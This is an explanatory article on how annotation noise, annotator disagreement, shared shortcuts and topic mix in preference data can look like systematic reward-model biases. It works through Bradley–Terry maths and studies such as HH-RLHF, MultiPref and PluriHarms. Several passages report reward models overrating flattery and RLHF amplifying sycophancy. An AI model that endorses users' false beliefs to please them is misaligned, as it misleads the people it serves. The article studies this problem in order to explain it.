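# Annotation noise and topic-specific artefacts in preference data, and how they are mistaken for systematic reward-model biases

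## What are preference data, and what is a bias in a reward model?

Preference data are records of choices between texts. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, both responses and a label for the pick. AI developers collect hundreds of thousands of these pairs because they want language models to have qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact, and because people find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score responses, and its scores then guide the training of a language model.

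Some reward models have well-documented biases, such as scoring long answers or answers that flatter the user (sycophancy) too highly. A strong pattern in preference pairs can be mistaken for a sign of another such bias when it comes from the mix of topics in the prompts, the way the responses were generated, or a shortcut shared by many annotators (the people who choose the preferred response). Telling these causes apart requires knowing how preference pairs are made and what a reward model does with them.

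### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure of the same name in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a later alternative, adjusts the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

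To build the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models at the AI company Anthropic and choose between two responses at every turn. Workers who were asking for help were told to pick the more helpful and honest response. Workers who were "red-teaming", or trying to provoke bad behaviour, were told to pick the more harmful one. A choice therefore meant opposite things in the two halves of the project, so a label can be interpreted only alongside the instruction the worker received. A label is also only a relative judgement because, as Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong and the chosen one merely less so.

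To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two responses' scores. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$, then

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%, so people should choose it in about 73 comparisons out of 100. A difference of 2 raises the chance to about 88%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

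The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose $a$. The average loss is lowest when $a$ scores about 1 higher than the other response, whether people chose it for its accuracy, its bullet points or any other reason, because the loss depends only on the scores and the choices.

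In practice a hundred people hardly ever judge the same pair, and HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt. A reward model can learn from such data only by pooling pairs that share features, which are describable properties of a response, such as using lists or mentioning sustainability. Pooling makes the model useful on responses it has never scored, but it also lets accidental regularities in the data affect the scores.

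A good fit to the preference data doesn't rule out this problem, because a reward model that faithfully reproduces an accident of the data will also fit well. Bai and colleagues compared their models' score differences with the Bradley–Terry curve and found that models trained only on helpfulness data matched it very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The researchers limited their assurance about fit to responses like those in the training data.

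### Where a misleading pattern can enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write a preference dataset as a product of three distributions. With $x$ for the prompt, $a$ and $b$ for the responses and $y$ for the label:

$$\Pr(x,a,b,y) = \underbrace{\Pr(x)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(a,b \mid x)}_{\text{responses}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(y \mid a,b,x)}_{\text{labels}}$$

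Only the last factor describes how people choose, but an analyst who counts how often responses with some feature win is averaging over all three. The result is an apparent preference, meaning a statistical association between the feature and winning whose cause is not yet known.

The mix of prompts in a dataset can change whether a type of response looks popular, even when annotators' preferences stay the same. Suppose that responses advising the user to see a doctor win 70% of their comparisons on prompts about worrying symptoms, and 20% on all other prompts, where the advice is irrelevant. If 10% of these comparisons are about symptoms, the advice wins 25% overall and looks unpopular. If 80% are about symptoms, it wins 60% and looks popular.

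Real preference datasets differ a great deal in their prompts. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values and two on something controversial. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, lets visitors type whatever they like (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

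The responses limit preference data in a different way, because people can choose only among what they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith and others a secular answer, but if the language model produces only secular answers, the data cannot record the difference. The researchers sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the researchers instead prompted a model to write four responses with diverse values, and they used this method to build their dataset, Community Alignment.

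The way responses are generated can also correlate two features, so that a preference for one looks like a preference for the other. Kirk and colleagues instructed their models to stay within 50 words partly to keep length from confounding the ratings. On LMArena, the pool of responses also changes over time, because the platform picks the two models and, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, changes its sampling weights when it adds or retires models.

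At the labelling stage, the method of recording choices can introduce its own pattern. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, so the dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher. This removes the early comments' advantage but not herding, the tendency of a visible high score to attract more votes. The dataset's creators list herding as a limitation.

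These five datasets recur throughout the literature on the subject:

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers ask for help or try to provoke harm | Two, from Anthropic's language models | The more helpful or the more harmful response; 169,352 comparisons by Zhang and colleagues' count |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants from 75 countries, two thirds of conversations on values or controversy | Up to four at the opening turn, from a pool of 21 models | Ratings from 1 to 100 in 8,011 conversations |
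| Community Alignment | Partly preset, partly the annotators' own | Four, mostly from one model prompted for diverse values | One choice out of four; 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries |
| LMArena | Visitors' own, on any subject | Two, from anonymous models | A, B, tie or both bad; about 240,000 votes by January 2024 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit posts in 18 subject forums | Comments by Reddit users | Net votes; 385,000 pairs |

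Movva and colleagues analysed all five sources, using the second version of the Reddit dataset and two public releases from LMArena. The larger release contains 140,000 conversations, which LMArena (2025) collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025.

### Five things that one pattern can be

In the dataset described earlier, advice to see a doctor wins only 25% of its comparisons. Several quite different things could cause or contribute to this result.

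Tired annotators sometimes press the wrong button. If they do so regardless of what the responses contain, the errors are *random label noise*. Such noise cannot make the advice look unpopular when it is not, because it pulls every win rate towards 50%. If one label in ten were wrong, a true win rate of about 19% would appear as 25%.

Annotators may instead skim, take the line about the doctor for a brush-off, and reject the response without weighing the rest, although their instructions ask which answer is more helpful. Their errors then favour responses without the line. Such errors are *directional label noise*, and a shortcut that a group of annotators share is an annotator habit. Something similar happened in HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but the workers still often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, presumably because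 they had not clicked on them.

A *topic-specific artefact* can occur even when every label is right. For example, if the prompts ask about recipes, travel and stiff legs after a run, and the language model adds its line about seeing a doctor where it isn't needed, annotators sensibly prefer the response without it. The error is to assume that the same preference applies when a user has chest pain. An apparent preference of this type does not hold when the topics or the candidate responses change.

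Or suppose that the annotators are all nurses. They may have thought carefully and still have no use for the advice, even when the prompt describes worrying symptoms. That is a *genuine but local preference*, which is stable but a poor guide to what the general public wants. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. The natural explanation is that people want different things on a forum than from an assistant at work, though the candidate responses also differ between these datasets, which may cause some of the reversal. The documentation of the Stanford dataset includes a related warning that a model trained on the cooking forum will predict choices on the car forum poorly. A local preference and a topic-specific artefact would explain this poor transfer equally well.

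A *systematic bias* here is a reward model's consistent preference for an undesirable feature when an analyst holds the rest of the response as constant as possible. It is a property of the model, not of the labels. In this example, the undesirable feature would be the absence of a warning that the user needs. A biased model would give a response a lower score with the line about the doctor than without it, for chest pain as well as for recipes. A consistent preference for correct answers is not a bias in this sense, because developers want the model to have it.

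### Misreading the data and learning the artefact

The same people might welcome advice to see a doctor on other prompts, so an analyst who finds the 25% figure can't conclude that they dislike such advice in general. Nor can the analyst conclude that any reward model trained on these pairs must be biased against it. A reward model takes in the prompt together with the response, so if its training pairs include enough prompts about symptoms, it can learn that the advice loses on recipes and wins on chest pain, which would not be a bias.

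The reward model can go wrong whatever an analyst believes. Suppose the line appears in the training pairs almost only where it is out of place. A rule that marks the line down everywhere then fits the pairs about as well as one that marks it down only where it is irrelevant, and the training loss barely distinguishes between them. If the fitted model follows the broader rule, the artefact in the data has become a real bias in the model, which will penalise the advice for chest pain too. A language model trained against its scores will tend to drop the advice. This can happen even if the feature influenced nobody's choice because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn features that merely correlate with the labels.

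Movva and colleagues' analysis of Community Alignment contains a case where both mistakes are possible. A response's estimated chance of winning was 34 percentage points lower when it emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options. After looking at examples, they concluded that sustainability was not relevant to those prompts, and they advised developers to make sure that reward models do not carry the penalty over to prompts where it is relevant. This win-rate effect was measured on the labels, and one can tell whether a reward model trained on those labels has the bias only by checking the model's scores.

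## Why do annotators disagree, and how much of it is noise?

A win-rate effect, such as the sustainability penalty in Community Alignment, is an average over many labels, so its meaning depends on how people chose those labels. People who compare the same two responses often choose differently. Mistakes account for some of this disagreement, but studies of its causes attribute more of it to vague requests and differences in taste. Some labels also come from people who had no settled opinion, and some from shortcuts that many annotators share.

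### How often do annotators agree?

Some of the main preference datasets can't be used to study disagreement between annotators, because only one person judged each pair. These include HH-RLHF and PRISM, as Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?*. Researchers measure agreement using datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's scores for the two responses in a pair shows which one that person preferred.

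*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair in these datasets as divergent if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Jha compared the experts in MultiPref with each other and with the crowdworkers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to rejudge comparisons that visitors to a public website had made between chatbots that search the web. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way of generating preference data automatically, includes a check on human annotators.

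| Data | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All four annotators | Divergent on 39% of pairs; kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators | Divergent on 24% of pairs; kappa 0.39 |
| MultiPref | The two experts | Different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a label |
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers, on 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous | Different labels on 23.6% of pairs, opposite winners on 9.2% |
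| Search Arena | Experts and the original visitor | Same winner in 68% of cases, leaving out ties; 100 votes |
| TaP | Human annotators | Agreement on nearly 80% of 300 samples |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, an agreement rate of 68% gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36. The version in the table also penalises large differences between two people's labels more than small ones.

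The rates are hard to compare, partly because some tasks allow ties and others don't. They also depend on whom developers hire and which pairs they keep. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that OpenAI selected evaluators who agreed with its researchers. Selecting evaluators this way can raise agreement without making the labels more representative. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues put back for their analysis.

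Experts also disagree with each other. MultiPref was designed on the assumption that annotators within a group would not vary, but the two experts gave different labels on half of the pairs. Jha found that expert and crowd majorities differed about as often when one of the two language models was much better overall as when the models were evenly matched.

Language models used as judges agree with one another more than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP*. They can still be unreliable despite this agreement. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, three model judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

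An agreement rate also doesn't show why people disagreed. Suppose two people agree on 68% of pairs. Every pair might have a right answer that each person independently misses 20% of the time. They then agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which adds up to 68%. Or there might be no mistakes at all, if everyone prefers the same response on 36% of pairs and tastes are evenly split on the other 64%. The agreement rate is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 68%. Only the first case contains random label noise. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again. People who make random errors would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while people with stable tastes would repeat their choices.

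### How many labels are wrong?

Estimates of annotation error depend heavily on the standard of correctness used. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark. All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs. At most three agreed on 26%, including 7% on which none did. Agreement was this low on 39% of harmlessness pairs and 21% of helpfulness pairs.

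The 26% refers to conflicts between people and reward models, and the people may be right in some of them. If most of the eight models overrate long answers, for example, they will disagree with an annotator who correctly chose a short one. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three new annotators judge 160 of the pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, and explain their choices. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

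Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, for example, the label favoured a response that suggested talking to the dog to find out what it needs over one that recommended a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues blamed simple mislabelling for 64% of the pairs where no reward model supported the original label and most of the new annotators also rejected it. Since the reward models unanimously opposed only 7% of labels, such clear mistakes make up less than 5% of the dataset. Mistakes elsewhere in the data would add to that figure, and the samples are small.

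Mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed among themselves. The main causes were different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depend on personal taste, such as where to go on a trip (28%). The original crowdworkers also had to pick one response from pairs in which the new annotators found both bad. The most common reasons for finding both bad were that both made harmful suggestions or that both were false or irrelevant.

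Other audits have used similar standards. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes one in which researchers calculated a reward gap for each pair (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) and treated a negative gap as a possible mislabel. This method flags dissenting opinions along with mistakes. If 100 people report their preferences accurately and 73 prefer the same response, even a perfect reward model gives a negative gap for the other 27 labels. In another audit, the builders of a reward-model benchmark removed incorrect labels by hand, using their own judgement as the standard.

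### Where does the disagreement come from?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 100 divergent pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and listed ten sources of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several sources, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
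|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

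One user made an underspecified request for the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Another disagreement concerned verbosity. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53.

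More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The last row of the table covers responses that contain mistakes, but one annotator may have missed a mistake or both may have noticed it and weighed it differently, so even this row doesn't measure labelling errors.

Reward-model developers often keep only the majority label, which treats the outvoted labels as noise. These findings undermine that assumption. If someone who likes short answers is outvoted on the necklace question, taking the majority label discards an accurate report of what that person wanted. A different group of annotators might also have preferred the other answer by majority.

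The 75% figure is an imperfect estimate of how much disagreement is not noise. The sample excluded pairs on which nobody felt strongly, and these are probably the pairs where people choose most haphazardly. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the examples. Since two responses nearly always differ in length, verbosity can look like the cause even when it influenced nobody. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6 on both datasets.

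Later work has examined how much of the disagreement depends on who the annotators are. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (harmful). The prompts were requests to a language model, and the raters saw no responses. Features of the prompts, such as a mention of child harm, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits. The differences were still systematic. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men and more educated or more liberal people gave lower ones.

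### Answers without an opinion behind them

Besides making mistakes and differing in taste, annotators may disagree because some have no preference to report. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes.

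Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for non-attitudes in preference data. Some PRISM participants rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which these ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including a participant who rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like misreadings or other failures of the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not settled.

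These proportions describe ratings that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain: it was about 20% of comparable pairs of ratings in the main analysis, but about 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool. PRISM participants also rated several responses side by side, so a greeting could score higher next to weak alternatives than next to strong ones.

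Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect a dataset differently. A non-attitude acts as random label noise if it is unrelated to the content of the response. A constructed preference depends on what the annotator notices, so it can favour a particular feature and become directional label noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much wording affected ratings in PluriHarms by comparing three pairs of its prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan that involved suppressing its automatic shutdown. Three pairs are a narrow basis for a general rate, and people may have seen real differences between the prompts. The average ratings of the two reactor prompts,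 for example, differed by 15 points.

### Does filtering remove noise or a point of view?

If some annotators answer without an opinion, removing them might improve the data. To find out what this would change, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of that person's ratings picked at random}}$$

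A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

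Filtering also changed some majority verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and used a cut-off of 50 points to decide whether the majority considered a prompt harmful. The paper's main text says 18.6% of verdicts flipped after filtering. But according to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent annotators, and another 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent ones. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the figure in the main text seems to combine two opposite filters. PluriHarms is unusually sensitive to any change of annotators because Li and colleagues deliberately filled it with borderline prompts.

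The correlation could arise without any non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret it as a sign that unstable judgements make the aggregate more permissive, but the ratio compares a person's ratings of *different* prompts on one theme, and these prompts can range from benign to dangerous. Someone who gives 10 to a harmless question about children and 95 to a dangerous one is drawing a sensible distinction, but will have a higher ratio than someone who gives 95 to everything that mentions children, whose ratio will be close to 0. People who make such distinctions will also have lower average ratings, which could produce the correlation.

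The filter would mostly exclude people who rate prompts leniently. It probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group, since demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. Some lenient raters may be careless, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that leniency partly reflects people's backgrounds and outlook, so filtering by the ratio risks removing a point of view along with the noise. Having people rate the same item twice is a cleaner test of instability, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

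### Shortcuts that annotators share

An annotator habit can do more damage than scattered mistakes because it pushes many labels in the same direction. Researchers have seen some of these habits in people's choices and others only in models' behaviour.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors that human annotators perceived. Because they varied the tone on purpose, this is stronger evidence than a correlation in an existing dataset.

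Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes on Search Arena and found that visitors tended to choose responses with more citations. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Visitors seem to have rewarded citations without checking them, but chatbots that retrieve more material also cite more, so their answers may have been better in other ways.

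Researchers who read scientific answers behave differently. On SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed (*SciArena*, 2025). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, controlling for length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations *lowered* a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Favouring responses with more citations is therefore a habit of some annotators on some tasks, and analysts shouldn't assume it in every dataset.

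**Lists and formatting.** *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found format biases in both human preferences and models that judge responses. But annotators' tastes differ, as the disagreements over format in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined list formatting along with length, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and suggests that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data. It mainly studies where models diverge from people, so its results can't simply be treated as evidence about annotators.

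Language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could be responsible. They identified words that a Llama model used much more often after training that included human feedback, then showed people 30 pairs of scientific abstracts with similar content and length but different amounts of this vocabulary. People chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time for pairs that featured the word "nuanced".

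This is evidence from human choices, but they were made in an experiment and are not from the data that trained Llama. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the main significance test treated 4,039 ratings as independent even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and pairs, but it tested whether the rate differed from zero instead of from 50%. Its reported values imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The experiment also suggests some careless labelling, since the researchers excluded 158 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks.

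*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) proposes a similar origin for another verbal tic, in which a model gives one description, then replaces it with a better one. Here the evidence comes only from model output, and the paper acknowledges that the link to annotators is an inference.

Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response has too much influence, among the common problems in preference data. However, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured it in trained reward models, by adding short openings associated with different genders and races to responses. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences data scored responses with a female prefix above those with a male prefix or none. Models trained on HH-RLHF favoured responses with no prefix, perhaps because personal openings look out of place in machine-written text. The models react to opening words,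 but this doesn't establish that the annotators did.

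## When does label noise average out, and when does it look like a preference?

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they favour one kind of response, as well as on how many there are. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, two equally good responses still win equally often. But if the same number of errors all favour lists, lists gain an advantage that collecting more labels does not remove.

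### Errors unrelated to the responses

Suppose that attentive annotators would prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $p$, and that each label then flips with probability $e$. The label will favour $a$ if the annotator preferred $a$ and the label did not flip, or if the annotator preferred $b$ and it did. The observed win rate is therefore

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

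If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, response $a$ wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 68% of the time. The log-odds, and with them the score difference in a Bradley–Terry model, fall from 1.39 to 0.75. Subtracting one half from each side of the formula gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

so the lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, but $a$ stays ahead.

This result requires a flip rate below one half, because at one half every comparison is a coin toss and above it the order reverses. It also requires that a label be equally likely to flip whichever response the annotator preferred and whatever the responses contain.

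Even then, more labels don't remove the effect of noise on the observed rate, which approaches 68% rather than 80%. They do make it clearer which response is ahead, although noise multiplies the number of labels needed by about $1/(1-2e)^2$, or 2.8 in the example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, similarly warns that annotation errors can weaken the relationships that researchers estimate.

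Whether the smaller margins matter depends on how a developer uses the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough if the developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so the size of the score differences matters too. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a developer could correct for it by halving the penalty.

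However, random noise shrinks the log-odds of strong preferences proportionally more than those of weak ones. With a flip rate of 20%, a true win rate of 60% becomes 56%, and the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.24. A true win rate of 95% becomes 77%, and the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.21. At this flip rate, the log-odds can't exceed 1.39, however strong the preference is.

This uneven shrinkage can change which kind of response scores higher on average. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compare responses that endorse a user's false belief with those that correct it. They prove that, with unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing responses score higher on average exactly when their log-odds of beating correcting ones are positive on average. Endorsing responses can therefore be slightly favoured in most comparisons and still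 score lower on average, if they are strongly disfavoured in a few.

Suppose that a language model is equally likely to produce any of ten flattering replies, and annotators compare each of them with the same honest reply. Nine of the flattering replies win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the honest reply scores higher than the average flattering one. If 10% of labels now flip at random, the nine win 58% of the time and the absurd one wins 10.8%, which raises the average to +0.08. Each comparison still has the same winner, but the flattering replies now score higher on average than the honest reply, and light training on these scores would make the language model more flattering.

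### Errors that favour a feature

Suppose two responses are equally good and only one has a list. In 10% of judgements, the annotator picks the one with the list without reading further. That response wins all of these judgements and half of the rest, or 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 55%, which raises its log-odds of winning by 0.20. Half of the automatic choices match what the annotator would have chosen anyway, so only 5% of the labels are wrong.

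A habit of always choosing the response with a list can reverse the order of two responses, whereas random label flips at a rate below 50% cannot. If annotators with this habit supply 10% of the labels, and attentive annotators would choose the response with the list 45% of the time, it wins 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 50.5% of comparisons.

Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias. With 100 comparisons of equally good responses, an observed win rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 65%, which includes the true value of 50%. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to between 54% and 56%. An analyst would then have strong statistical evidence for a preference that attentive annotators don't have.

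Opposite habits can cancel out. If another 10% of judgements automatically go *against* the list, the win rate returns to 50%. What matters is the difference between the two rates. If labels wrongly switch to the response with the list with probability $e_+$ and away from it with probability $e_-$, then

$$\tilde p = e_+ + (1-e_+-e_-)\,p.$$

Setting $e_+ = e_-$ gives the formula for random noise, and setting $e_+ = 0.1$ and $e_- = 0$ gives the list example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses the same formula for automatic checkers, which mark a language model's answers right or wrong during training. The paper reviews 58 studies and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

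### When some topics are noisier than others

A single flip rate for a whole dataset is a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, though some of that disagreement will reflect taste. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the content and on how the two responses are related. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when the responses are close in quality. In their simulations, an annotator picks the better response with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta r})$, where $\Delta r$ is the quality gap and $\beta$ the annotator's ability. This probability never falls below one half, so the errors weaken the average preference in close comparisons but don't reverse it.

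Noise that differs between topics can be more misleading. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comparisons on recipes and tax law, and labels flip 5% of the time on recipes and 35% of the time on tax law. The table shows the effect on three features.

| True win rate on recipes | True win rate on tax | Observed on recipes | Observed on tax | True average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
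| 80% | 80% | 77% | 59% | 80% | 68% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 41% | 20% | 32% |
| 70% | 30% | 68% | 44% | 50% | 56% |

In the first row, annotators like the feature equally on both topics, but the log-odds are 1.21 on recipes and 0.36 on tax. If 90% of the feature's comparisons were about tax, its overall win rate would be 61%, making it look much less popular than it is. An unpopular feature that is common in tax answers would look more popular than it is, with a win rate of 39% instead of 20%.

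The last row is more troubling because the feature appears to have an advantage when, on average, it has none. The noise hides more of its losses on tax than of its wins on recipes. An apparent preference can therefore arise even when the errors within each topic are completely random.

Annotators who can't judge an answer may also fall back on a visible feature such as length. Suppose two answers about tax are equally good. If 40% of judgements go automatically to the longer one and the rest split evenly, the longer answer wins 70% of the time. Length then appears to matter more on topics that annotators understand less well.

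### Shifts that many annotators share

Working conditions might also push many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label under prolonged stress may come to favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay giving advice. They write the resulting win rate as

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\,\delta(x),$$

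where $p_0$ is the win rate without stress, $f$ is the share of judgements made under stress, and $\delta(x)$ is the change that stress causes on prompt $x$. The change might be close to zero for a factual question and positive for a message about grief. If a fifth of judgements come from stressed annotators and stress adds 15 percentage points, the win rate rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 points. Two evenly matched responses then win 53% and 47% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12.

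A dataset-wide average could easily hide this. If only 5% of prompts are about distress, a 3-point shift on those prompts changes the overall win rate by 0.15 points.

Small score differences can have large effects in training. In the idealised theory the paper uses, a score difference of $\Delta r$ between two responses multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring response instead of the other by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

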